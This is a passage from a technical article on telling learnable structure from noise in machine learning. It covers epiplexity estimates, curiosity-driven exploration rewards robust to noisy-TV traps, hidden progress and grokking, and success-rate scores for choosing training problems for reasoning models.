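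The second estimate, from *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), does give a valid description. It uses two networks, a teacher and a student.

1. The teacher trains on real data in the usual way.
2. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches, using random numbers that anyone can reproduce from an agreed seed.
3. The encoder chooses one candidate, by a rule that makes the choice equivalent to a random draw from the teacher, and records its number.
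4. The student trains on that candidate, and the process repeats.

Anyone with the starting weights, the seed and the recorded numbers can rebuild the student exactly. Recording a choice takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the teacher from the student, plus a small overhead. If the two networks agree, the first candidate is accepted. When both networks predict 50/50 on coin flips, the choices therefore add almost nothing to the description, however many flips there are.

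Finding a suitable candidate could take about 2^d attempts for a divergence of d bits, so the researchers skip the search. They draw the student's training data directly from the teacher and add up the divergences. According to Qiu and colleagues, this takes 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. Finzi and colleagues found it 2 to 10 times slower in practice than the first method.

This method also has weaknesses. The code describes the student, which only approximates the teacher. Its length never decreases, so it still counts anything the student learned and later forgot. The length also depends on the path the teacher takes. Qiu and colleagues shortened the code by averaging the teacher's weights over time, because otherwise some bits are used to encode the teacher's random fluctuations.

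The first estimate is typically several times larger than the second. The two rank similar datasets in roughly the same order, though Finzi and colleagues warn that this is not guaranteed. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither naturally provides a signal that takes little compute to calculate for each batch and that a network could train on directly. Both estimates are better suited to assessing a dataset than to choosing the learner's next example.

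### Patterns from simple rules

Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on *elementary cellular automata*. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and a rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, each a table with eight entries. The networks were given a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later.

Rule 15 copies the left neighbour and inverts it, so 48 steps move the row along by 48 places. The networks learned this quickly, and both epiplexity and entropy were low. With rule 30, which produces chaotic patterns, the loss did not fall, so the estimated entropy was as high as possible and the epiplexity was close to zero. Rule 54 produces small structures that travel and collide. The loss kept falling slowly as the researchers added computing power, so entropy was moderate and epiplexity was high.

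The estimates match most people's impression of the three patterns, but they don't follow from the formal definition. A simple program can calculate the final row exactly with 48 × 64 = 3,072 table lookups, far fewer operations than these networks use to predict it. Under that definition, with a time limit equal to the networks' computing budget, all three rules would therefore have almost no entropy and very little epiplexity. The experiment instead measured what is random or structured for a transformer that must predict the final row directly.

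In a variant with 32 cells and four steps, networks could learn even rule 30. The researchers hid up to five of the starting cells. The loss fell to the number of hidden bits, the lowest possible value, but the computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with that number. Epiplexity rose as they hid more cells, presumably because the network had to learn to work out which hidden values fitted the part of the row it had already seen.

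Another test used Markov chains over eight symbols, each defined by a table whose eight rows give the probabilities of the next symbol after each current one. Every training example contained a new random table followed by 512 symbols generated from it, and the researchers varied how many of the table's rows the network saw. With the complete table, the network only has to look up probabilities. With no table, it has to estimate them all from the sequence so far. With some rows missing, it has to do both, and its final loss showed that it had learned to. Estimated epiplexity was higher with a partial table than with a complete table or none.

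The program that generated the sequences had the complete table, so it didn't have to estimate anything. Predicting data can therefore require more structure than producing it, at least for a learner that can't try every possibility.

The last of these tests shows that more computing power can reduce epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the state of rule 54 after 64 steps. One network predicted the final row directly. The other, called looped, wrote out every fourth row on the way. At small budgets the direct network gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as it improved. Above a certain budget the looped network suddenly did better, and both the total description and the epiplexity dropped. The researchers think it had probably learned the rule itself and was applying it step by step, so it did not need the more complicated shortcuts that the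 direct network had learned. Networks that wrote out only one, three or seven intermediate rows had no advantage over the direct one.

High epiplexity can therefore come from a simple rule that the learner has too little computing power to apply. The researchers expect such reversals to be rare in natural data, where more computing power usually reveals more structure.

### Text, chess and images

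The same team used the teacher–student code to compare five billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, with networks of up to 160 million parameters. Web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images contained the most information overall, but more than 99% of it, mainly the exact brightness of individual pixels, was random to these networks. Qiu and colleagues later added random strings and endlessly repeating strings as controls. Both scored very low, images scored much higher, and text scored highest.

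For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues used published scaling laws, in which the part of the loss due to limited data falls as (D₀/D)^β after D training tokens. For a dataset of n tokens and unlimited computing power, the area under the loss curve is then

epiplexity ≈ β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × n^(1−β)

Their constants for language are β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion. For a trillion tokens, they give about 62 billion nats, or 3% of the total description. For 32 by 32 pixel images, the constants are β = 0.399 and D₀ = 1.95 million, which give about 3.5 billion nats, or 0.15%, for the same number of tokens.

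Text scores higher in this calculation because its loss keeps falling for longer. That could mean text contains more to learn, or that transformers learn text less efficiently than they could. The scores also depend on how the data is represented. Estimated epiplexity rose considerably when researchers encoded images with a learned vocabulary of visual patches instead of single pixels. Both methods rank text above images, so that ranking is fairly well supported, but it applies only to transformers and these encodings.

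### The cost of learning and the gain from it

For the tallying learner, we can calculate exactly what the area under a loss curve measures. Here the learner uses *Krichevsky–Trofimov* estimates, which add a half to each count instead of one. *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series* (2008) reports that this halves the error bound of the add-one rule, and that no other predictor can do much better in the worst case.

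A learner that doesn't know the bias of a coin loses some extra bits, on top of the entropy, while it finds out. After n tosses the total extra loss is about

½ log₂(n/(2πe)) + log₂ π

Boucheron, Garivier and Gassiat (2008), in *Coding on countably infinite alphabets*, give this as the smallest extra loss that any predictor can guarantee for every possible bias. *Asymptotic Redundancies for Universal Quantum Coding* quotes a more detailed formula by Clarke and Barron, with two terms that depend on the actual bias. These terms cancel with the half counts, so the extra loss is the same for a fair coin and a 90/10 coin, as long as n is large and the coin doesn't always land the same way.

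The learner now reads 10,000 symbols from the fair coin and 10,000 from the noisy XOR. In both cases, each of the four pairs appears about 2,500 times. The extra loss for each pair is 3.60 + 1.65 = 5.25 bits, or 21 bits in total.

| Bits over 10,000 symbols | Fair coin | Noisy XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the source | 10,000 | 4,690 |
| Extra loss while learning | 21 | 21 |
| Total loss | 10,021 | 4,711 |
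| Loss if it always predicted 50/50 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Bits saved by learning | −21 | 5,289 |

In both cases the learner had to estimate four frequencies, which took 21 bits. This saved about 5,300 bits on the noisy XOR and none on the coin. How much the learner had to learn is therefore a different quantity from how much its predictions improved. The two also grow at different rates. With 100,000 symbols, learning the frequencies takes only about 28 bits, while the saving on the noisy XOR grows tenfold.

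The area under the loss curve and above the final loss measures the extra loss a learner incurs while learning. For this learner, it is about 18 bits for both the coin and the noisy XOR if we measure the final loss on fresh data, or about 24 bits for both if we measure it on the symbols already seen. By this estimate, the two contain equal amounts of structure. But the coin's area comes entirely from early mistakes, when the learner fits patterns to the first few tosses and then has to unlearn them.

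A learner with a longer memory would make this worse. If it kept a tally for each combination of the last ten bits, it would have 1,024 tallies, and learning that they should all stay near one half would take over 1,200 bits on the same 10,000 tosses. The estimate would rise with the size of the learner, even though the coin has no structure.

The formal definition avoids this problem because it compares all programs that run within the time limit. For the coin, a program that predicts 50/50 without keeping tallies is shorter than the tallying program and has a loss 21 bits lower, so the definition selects it. For the noisy XOR, the best program states the rule and the error rate directly. It is perhaps 30 bits longer than the program that predicts 50/50, but its loss is 5,310 bits lower.

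An estimate from one fixed learner does not include such a comparison. The full procedure of Finzi and colleagues comes closer, because it varies the network's size and training length and keeps the combination with the shortest total. If the candidates include an untrained network that predicts 50/50, that network will have the shortest total on coin flips, and the estimate will be zero. But the researchers also recommend using the area under the curve of a single existing training run as a rough guide. Anyone who does this should also check how far the loss fell below the untrained network's, since on coin flips it would not fall at all.

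## Does learning progress keep exploring agents away from noise?

An exploring agent needs a reward at every step, while the world model that supplies the reward is still learning, so the agent can't use a finished loss curve to decide where to go. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several rewards that should fade when the agent observes noise. Some of them estimate how much of the prediction error is noise instead of measuring progress.

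### Disagreement between models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five world models instead of one. Each model starts from different random weights and trains on its own random sample of the agent's experiences. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

reward = average over the models of ‖model's prediction − average prediction‖²

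The models' predictions differ where the agent has little experience. They converge as it gains more, even for noise, because a model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average outcome. Suppose five learners each estimate how often a fair coin lands heads from their own sample of 100 tosses. The squared error of each prediction stays near 0.25 however many tosses there are, but the variance between the five estimates is about 0.0025 and shrinks with more tosses.

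Pathak and colleagues tested this on *Noisy MNIST*, a task built from images of handwritten digits. A 0 is always followed by another 0, but a 1 is followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. After training, prediction error was still higher on the 1s than on the 0s, while disagreement had fallen almost to zero on both. The ensemble also did better than prediction error in the maze with a television and a remote control. Without the television, the two did about equally well.

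This reward doesn't depend on what happens next, so the agent can compute it before acting and use its gradient to improve the policy. A robot arm trained this way touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an arm rewarded for prediction error. The two trained arms also used different learning algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

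*URLB* (2021), a benchmark for agents that explore without outside rewards, describes disagreement as not susceptible to the noisy TV. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* disputes this, saying that ensembles cannot reliably resist random observations. In its own grid-world tests, however, ensembles did resist them, while random network distillation was trapped. Ensembles may be vulnerable because the image on the television is also an input to the next prediction. If every image is new, the models have never trained on that input and may disagree about what follows it.

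### Subtracting the predicted noise

An ensemble multiplies the cost of the world model. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, used one network with two outputs, a prediction of each pixel and a variance v that says how far off the prediction is likely to be. For each pixel, the network minimises

squared error / v + λ log v

and the agent receives

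reward = squared error − η v

Raising v reduces the first term of the loss but increases the second. The loss is lowest when v equals the average squared error divided by λ. With λ and η both set to 1, v settles at the variance of the noise, and the average reward on noise is zero.

The settings were less neutral in the experiments on the games Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, where the team set λ to 1 and η to 2 and allowed negative rewards. The average reward on noise that the network has fully learned is then minus the variance, so the agent had a reason to avoid the television. With a television that showed random photographs, this agent did far better than agents using prediction error, inverse-dynamics features or random network distillation.

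A more basic difficulty is that v fits the whole current error, including the part due to ignorance, so a transition that the agent can learn only slowly can look like noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to separate noise from ignorance cleanly, and that estimates of v may be unreliable in unfamiliar territory, where an exploring agent most needs them.

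They also found a noisy TV built into the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, and the banks move to random places whenever the car enters or leaves one. An agent rewarded for errors in inverse-dynamics features kept driving in and out, dropping dynamite whose explosions it also couldn't predict. With noise subtraction, the agent covered more of the maze but scored poorly by comparison, because the trapped agent had collected points when banks happened to reappear on top of it. Game scores are therefore an unreliable measure of exploration.

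### Deriving the reward from total improvement

Bhaskara and Wang derived a similar formula from learning progress, starting with all the agent's observations rather than only the latest one.

1. After each training step, add up the fall in the model's error over all the transitions visited so far. This is the reward for that step.
2. Add up these rewards over the whole run, counting late ones as much as early ones.
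3. Look at one transition in this total. If its error was 5 when the agent visited it and 4, 4.5 and 2 after the next three training steps, the improvements are 1, −0.5 and 2.5. They add up to 3, which is the first error minus the last.
4. The same cancellation happens for every transition, so the total equals the sum, over all visits, of the error at the visit minus the error at the end of training.
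5. The agent can't know the error at the end of training. Replace it with the noise floor, the average error that a fully trained model would still have there.

The result is

reward = current error − estimated noise floor

Both of Schmidhuber's 1991 rewards are special cases of error minus a floor. The floor is zero in the reward for raw error, and it is the error after one more training step in the reward for improvement.

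The final formula rewards reducible error, although it is derived from a sum of improvements. The sum in step 1 penalises a training step that damages old predictions, but step 5 drops this penalty by assuming that the model will eventually reach the floor everywhere. The final formula still rewards the agent for returning to something it has forgotten, since the error there is above the floor again.

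Bhaskara and Wang estimate the floor by training a second network, the *critic*, to predict the world model's error just after each update. They expected the critic to learn quickly, because judging how hard an observation is to predict is easier than predicting it. But the error just after an update equals the floor only where the world model has finished learning. Elsewhere, a perfectly accurate critic would give the same average reward as one-step improvement, but with less random variation.

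### A grid that is half noise

Bhaskara and Wang tested the idea, which they call *Curiosity-Critic*, on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell shows a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, every cell has a fixed pattern, and neighbouring patterns are shifted copies of each other. In the right half, a new coin flip sets each pixel on every visit. The agent starts on the noisy side of the boundary and moves one cell at a time. It usually goes to the neighbouring cell with the best record of rewards, but 30% of its moves are random. Negative rewards count as zero.

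The table shows the world model's average error on the learnable cells after 35,000 steps, over five runs. The last column gives the share of time the agents spent in the learnable half late in training.

| Reward | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Random network distillation, given the pixels | 6.84 | 1% |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 | 59% |
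| One-step improvement | 2.94 | 32% |
| None (random walk) | 2.35 | 43% |
| Random network distillation, given the position | 2.22 | 53% |
| Critic, separate estimate for each cell | 1.91 | 32% |
| Critic, neural network | 1.86 | 71% |
| Oracle that knows the true floor | 1.74 | 95% |

Rewarding improvement worked much better than rewarding error, but worse than walking at random. Bhaskara and Wang explain that a single update can greatly reduce the error on any cell, learnable or not. As with prediction gain, the reward is calculated on the same pattern that the model has just trained on. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for every pixel of a noisy cell, and one update moves each prediction 0.02 towards the value just shown. The error on that pattern falls from 7.07 to 6.79, so the agent gets a reward of 0.28 without learning anything, and it can get a similar reward on its next visit. On learnable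 cells, the reward falls towards zero as the model improves.

The random walk was also an unusually strong baseline, because the grid has no walls and the agent starts next to the learnable half, so it soon wanders there. A random walk would do much worse in a maze with long corridors. The result therefore shows that a naive measure of progress can be harmful under noise, but not that random exploration is generally better.

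The reason the critic did so well is less clear. Its estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true floor after 400 steps. On the learnable cells, where the true floor is zero, the estimate rose for about 500 steps and then fell along with the world model's error, so it tracked the current error rather than the final one. An accurate critic gives the same average reward as one-step improvement, so the critic's advantage must come from smoothing over many visits and cells, or from setting negative rewards to zero.

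Time in the learnable half doesn't explain the results either. The agent with a separate estimate for each cell spent no more time there than the one rewarded for one-step improvement, but its final error was a third lower. The agent that sought out rarely visited cells spent more time there than a random walker but learned far less. Which learnable cells an agent visits, and in what order, seems to matter too, but five runs on one small grid are too few to be sure.

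### Predicting the previous error

Self prediction gain avoids the bias towards noise by using fresh data. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, apply the same idea to exploring agents. Their method, *Learning Progress Monitoring*, uses two networks. The dynamics network predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. The error network receives the same inputs and predicts how large the dynamics network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is

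predicted log error before the update − actual log error now

The agent stores each new observation and its error. At regular intervals, it retrains the dynamics network on the observations and retrains the error network on a short queue of recent errors.

On noise, the predicted and actual errors are equal on average, so the reward in Learning Progress Monitoring averages zero. This reward subtracts the current error, while Curiosity-Critic's adds it. An agent that predicts badly in an unfamiliar room can therefore get a positive reward from Curiosity-Critic and a negative one from Learning Progress Monitoring, until its predictions improve.

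The agent could instead keep a copy of the old dynamics network and run it on the new observation. Hou and colleagues argue that such a single comparison fluctuates and can be negative even when the agent has learned something. But if an image happens to be unusually noisy, the old and new networks both have a large error on it, and subtracting one error from the other cancels the shared part. The error network can't do this because it predicts the typical error, but it certainly removes the need to keep the old network.

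The paper also claims that the reward is a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which would mean that more information always brings more reward. But its theorem shows only that, under the paper's assumptions, the reward is at least as large as the information gain divided by a constant, and that each is zero exactly when the other is. The reward could still fall while the information gain rises.

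A case with two candidate models and the constant set to 1 shows this. In the theorem, the reward is the average log error of the candidates, weighted by the agent's prior beliefs, minus the log error of the best candidate.

- An agent considers the two models equally likely, and the data gives one of them a log error 10 higher than the other's. The reward is 5 and the information gain is 0.69 nats.
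- An agent gives the better model only a 10% chance, and the data gives the worse model a log error 5 higher. The reward is 4.5, but the information gain is 1.96 nats.

A second theorem is supposed to show that the error network is necessary. Its proof depends on a model that fits the data better than the trained one, but Hou and colleagues assume the trained model fits best, so no such model exists. The theorem also averages over possible models, whereas the error network averages over the past errors of one model.

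A reward that is zero exactly when an agent learns nothing can still lead it to choose the option that teaches it less. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe an agent that can learn the results of four coin flips at once, or of only three, one at a time. Its information gain is 4 bits in the first case and 3 in the second. If the reward is instead the total absolute change in the probabilities the agent gives to the 16 possible results, it is still zero exactly when the agent learns nothing, but it is 1.875 for the four flips and 3 for the three, so the agent would choose the three. Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain avoids such mistakes if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each of them a nonzero probability.

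The experiments support Learning Progress Monitoring better than the theorems do. On Noisy MNIST, its rewards for the predictable and unpredictable digits were similar from the start and reached zero after about 150 training steps. Rewards from noise subtraction took about 400 steps to reach zero and differed between the two kinds of digit along the way. In a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 positions, the agent using Learning Progress Monitoring visited 1,434 positions when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when standing still brought up a random photograph, more than any rival in both cases.

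In the Atari tests, where doing nothing displayed a random photograph, its score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. The agent rewarded for distance between successive states had the best score in ordinary Space Invaders but lost all of it when the noise was added.

### Gradients that keep pointing the same way

All the progress measures so far compare errors. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, look for progress in the weights instead. *Momentum* is a running average of recent gradients. Changes that many samples agree on build up in it, while changes due to noise point in different directions and cancel. The score of a sample is

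(1/√d) × sum over the d weights of |gradient × momentum| / s

where s is roughly the average squared gradient of that weight. The division keeps weights with large gradients from dominating, and a lower limit on s, based on the size of the weight, stops the score from exploding when gradients become tiny.

For the one-weight coin predictor at its starting point, every toss gives a gradient of 0.5 in one direction or the other. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the average gradient has size 0.4, and the score is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.25 = 0.8. If the coin is fair, the average is close to zero. The paper's decay rate averages over roughly the last thousand gradients, so random variation produces a momentum of about 0.01 and a score of about 0.02.

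Blad and colleagues tested the score on image classifiers that could choose which group of images to train on. In one condition, each image had an arbitrary but fixed label, so the network could memorise all the labels. In the other, the labels changed at random every time, with up to 75% noise. The table gives the area under the loss curve relative to uniform sampling, so values below 1 mean faster learning.

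| Signal | Fixed labels, MNIST | Fixed labels, CIFAR-10 | Random labels, MNIST | Random labels, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| Squared gradient length | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Change in average loss | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Gradient-momentum coupling | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

When some groups were noisy, sampling by the new score did about as well as uniform sampling because it drew from all the groups almost equally, including the noisy ones. Once learning had stopped, it drew slightly more often from the noisy groups than from the clean group, whose gradients had vanished.

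The score was more useful for exploration. In the MultiRoom tasks, an agent sees only a small area in front of it and must get through a chain of closed doors. Turning reveals things its model could not have predicted, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors in inverse-dynamics features spends much of its time turning. Blad and colleagues kept those features but rewarded the agent with their score instead of the error. With six rooms, the original reward was hardly better than none, while the agent with the new score still solved the task. The unpredictability here comes from the agent's limited view, as it often would for a robot with a camera, rather than from true randomness.

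### The cost when there is no noise

Raw prediction error is the right reward in a deterministic world, so a noise-robust method that wrongly detects noise there reduces the reward for things the agent could still learn.

Hou and colleagues measured this drawback in MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited. The noisy version of the task adds an action that freezes the car and shows random numbers.

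| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Distance between successive states | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Distance in time from earlier states | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% |

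Learning Progress Monitoring ranked first with noise but fifth without it, and its loss to the ensemble without noise is better established than its win with noise. With noise, it led by 6 percentage points in coverage, but its own coverage had a spread of 14.6 points over five runs. Without noise, it trailed the ensemble by almost 15 points, with a smaller spread.

In other tests without noise, methods designed to resist it also did worse than some alternatives, by varying amounts. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders without a television, random network distillation and inverse-dynamics features did better than noise subtraction. Blad and colleagues found that prediction error did slightly better than their own score when labels were fixed. In the 3D maze without noise, an agent rewarded for reaching places far in time from those it had already visited covered 1,276 positions. The published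 averages imply about 1,269 for Learning Progress Monitoring, less than 1% fewer.

Methods that resist noise don't always perform worse when there is no added noise. Ensemble disagreement matched or slightly beat prediction error in most ordinary Atari games, though it needed five models. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, Learning Progress Monitoring scored within 20 million steps without added noise, while random network distillation needed 50 million.

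Whether Learning Progress Monitoring's robustness to noise makes up for its lower coverage in noise-free environments depends on how often the agent will meet noise and which method it would otherwise use. Taking the MountainCar averages at face value, Learning Progress Monitoring covers more on average than inverse-dynamics features if at least 21% of the agent's environments contain a noise trap, and more than the ensemble if at least about 71% do.

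## What if learnable data shows no progress at first?

Methods that resist noise can also reject learnable data. A learner that abandons a source once its loss stops falling will correctly abandon a fair coin. But on some learnable sources, the loss stays flat for thousands of training steps before it falls, so zero measured progress does not prove that there is nothing to learn.

### A flat loss on a hidden rule

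Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied *sparse parity*, a larger version of the XOR source. Each example is a string of n random bits, and its label is the XOR of k of them, which is 1 if an odd number of those k bits are 1s and 0 otherwise. The learner has to find out which k bits determine the label. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible rules.

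A nearly correct guess about which bits matter is no better than a completely wrong one. Suppose the label depends on bits 4, 17 and 32, and the learner uses bits 4, 17 and 33. Its prediction is right whenever bits 32 and 33 match, which is half the time.

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on this problem, with new examples at every step. The networks usually learned the rule within 100,000 steps on strings of up to 30 bits, of which two to four mattered. In almost all the designs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell rapidly. They also proved that when three or more bits matter, an idealised network spends nearly all its training time with an error of at least 49% if the strings are long enough.

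The average gradient is slightly different for the bits that matter, and this difference accumulates in the networks' weights. In a million runs, no network found the answer early, as some would have if they were searching at random.

Suppose each step moves every weight by one unit in a random direction and also moves the weights on the relevant bits by 0.02 units in a constant direction. After 100 steps, the random movement totals about 10 units and the constant movement 2. After 100,000 steps, they total about 300 and 2,000, because random movement grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Barak and colleagues therefore tracked the largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance rose while the loss was flat, and it looked clearly different when the network trained on noise.

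The distance from the starting weights takes little compute, since it needs only a copy of those weights, but it is informative only over a long record. The gradient-momentum score of Blad and colleagues averages over roughly a thousand gradients. In the example, random variation in that average would be about 0.022, enough to hide a steady movement of 0.02. If several sources train the same weights, we can't tell from the distance alone which one moved them.

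Learning that has already happened can also be hard to see in the loss. In one test, a network learned a three-bit parity although 49% of its training labels were flipped at random. The lowest possible loss on such labels is 0.9997 bits per label, so learning the rule perfectly lowers the loss by only 0.0003 bits from the 1 bit that guessing gives.

The plateau depends on the learner as well as the data. In very wide networks with polynomial activation functions and large batches, the error fell steadily from the start. If the labels contain no noise, Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, can find the relevant bits from about as many examples as there are bits in the string.

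### Memorising first, generalising later

A learner that trains repeatedly on a fixed set of examples can have a different kind of delay, between fitting those examples and generalising to new ones. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on half of all the equations for division modulo 97 and tested it on the rest. It answered the training equations almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the others barely improved for 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level. They called this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

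Progress signals would have been misleading for most of that run. Progress on the training equations ended almost at once, and progress on the test equations was negative from about step 100 to step 100,000 because the loss rose.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network was learning during such a delay. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113, or about 3,800 examples. The trained network represented numbers as rotations around a circle, using five frequencies, and added them by combining the rotations. The researchers used these frequencies to define two new measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only those five frequencies remain in the network's output. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when only those five are removed.

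| Phase | Epochs | Ordinary loss | Internal measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls on training data only | excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat on training and test data | excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | falls suddenly on test data | excluded loss levels off, restricted loss keeps falling |

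For 8,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the network was building the general rule while its ordinary losses stayed flat.

These measures can't guide the choice of data, because nobody knows which five frequencies to look for until the network has learned them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, says that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier snapshots of the network. Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis took a lot of manual work, applies to one task, and can't predict when the test loss will drop.

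A general measure of complexity would avoid the manual work, but it could fall while the network is learning. In the same network, the sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and fell faster during cleanup, because the general rule needed smaller weights than the memorised answers. L2 gain rewards growth in that sum, so it would have been negative while the network was learning the rule. Its absolute value would have detected the change, but would also have rewarded random movement of the weights.

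More data often shortens the delay. When Nanda and colleagues provided enough examples, the training and test losses fell together, though still suddenly. In one of Power and colleagues' tasks, when the amount of data was near the minimum needed, each 1% reduction raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. The training setup also affects the delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks.

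Longer training does not always lead to generalisation, however. Power and colleagues' networks did not generalise on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. The formula is short, but the researchers describe the data as effectively random to such a model. A learner could not tell from those 100,000 steps alone whether more training would help.

### Scoring problems by success rate

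Developers of reasoning models face this difficulty when they choose practice problems. The model attempts a problem several times, a checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Let p be the model's success rate, which is also its average reward. A success, with probability p, is 1 − p above the average. A failure, with probability 1 − p, is p below it. The variance of the reward is therefore

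p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) use this variance to choose problems and call it *learnability*. It is highest, at 0.25, when the model succeeds half the time, and zero when the model always fails or always succeeds.

Common training algorithms compare each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. The difference is the attempt's *advantage*. If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training. The same happens if every attempt succeeds. Foster and colleagues show, under some simplifying assumptions, that the expected improvement from a small training step is at most p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, times a factor that depends on the network. This is only an upper limit, so a high p(1 − p) does not guarantee any improvement.

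A low score can also hide real progress. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that eight attempts will all fail, making the estimated score zero. The success rate could have risen a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, without changing the estimate.

### The random answer key

The noise trap returns when a model can succeed by guessing. Suppose a question has four options, and after each attempt the checker picks the "correct" one at random. p stays at 0.25 whatever the model answers, so the score stays at 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. That is three quarters of the maximum, and more than twice the score of 0.09 for a learnable problem that the model solves 10% of the time. The random question also scores higher than any learnable problem that the model solves more than 75% of the time. Foster and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and give the example of asking whether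 a coin that was just flipped landed heads or tails.

The change in p is zero on the random question, so a learner that measures progress should stop selecting it. But small changes in p take many attempts to detect. With eight attempts before training and eight after, the measured success rate on the random question typically changes by about 0.17 by chance. Detecting a true change of 0.05 with reasonable confidence takes about 600 attempts before training and 600 after.

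Faulty answer keys in real datasets usually stay the same, so they are less of a problem. *SPELL* (2025), a method in which a model writes its own questions about long documents, relies on this. When the recorded answer is wrong, p is near zero if the model consistently gives a different answer, and near one if it consistently gives the recorded one. Both cases score low. The problem is worse for multiple-choice questions, where guesses often succeed. *CasePlay* (2026), which generates multiple-choice questions from medical case reports, adds a separate reward for question quality because accuracy mainly reflects a question's difficulty, not its usefulness for training.

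### Results with success-rate scores

Foster and colleagues drew four times as many problems as they needed for each training batch, had the model attempt each one eight times, and kept those with the highest scores. They compared this with ordinary sampling in five combinations of training algorithm and mathematics dataset, using models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Selection raised final test accuracy in all five, by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points. Models trained this way also reached the best accuracy of ordinary sampling in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps.

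The extra attempts used for selection lengthened each step from 220 to 280 seconds with PPO, a standard algorithm. A 2.5-fold reduction in steps on competition mathematics problems was therefore roughly a twofold reduction in time. Selection by this score barely improved a model that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning, although plenty of high-scoring problems remained.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, used a bandit to choose categories of problems, much as Graves and colleagues did. The payoff was the average size of the advantage, ignoring its sign. In the algorithm they used, GRPO, each advantage is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, so for rewards of 0 and 1 the average size is

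2p(1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p))

This is also highest at p = 0.5, but it falls more slowly on either side. The random four-option question would score 0.87 out of 1.

They trained two models on puzzles at the three easiest levels and tested them on a harder level. For mathematics, they trained on a standard set of competition problems and tested on several other sets, including the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

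| Test problems | 3B model, random order | 3B model, bandit | 7B model, random order | 7B model, bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 47.9 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 55.5 |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 28.5 | 34.5 | 32.1 | 35.5 |
| ARC-1D (finding a rule from examples) | 31.3 | 38.1 | 43.6 | 41.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 17.5 |

The bandit helped the smaller model on all four tests but the larger one on only two, and the AIME gains are about one problem out of 30. With a fixed order from easy to hard, the smaller model did much worse on Countdown, scoring 32.1%, so adapting to the model seems to matter more than starting with easy problems. Both studies' results show that success-rate scores can save training on ordinary problems, but neither study added questions with random answers to test whether the scores resist noise.

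### When the model sets its own problems

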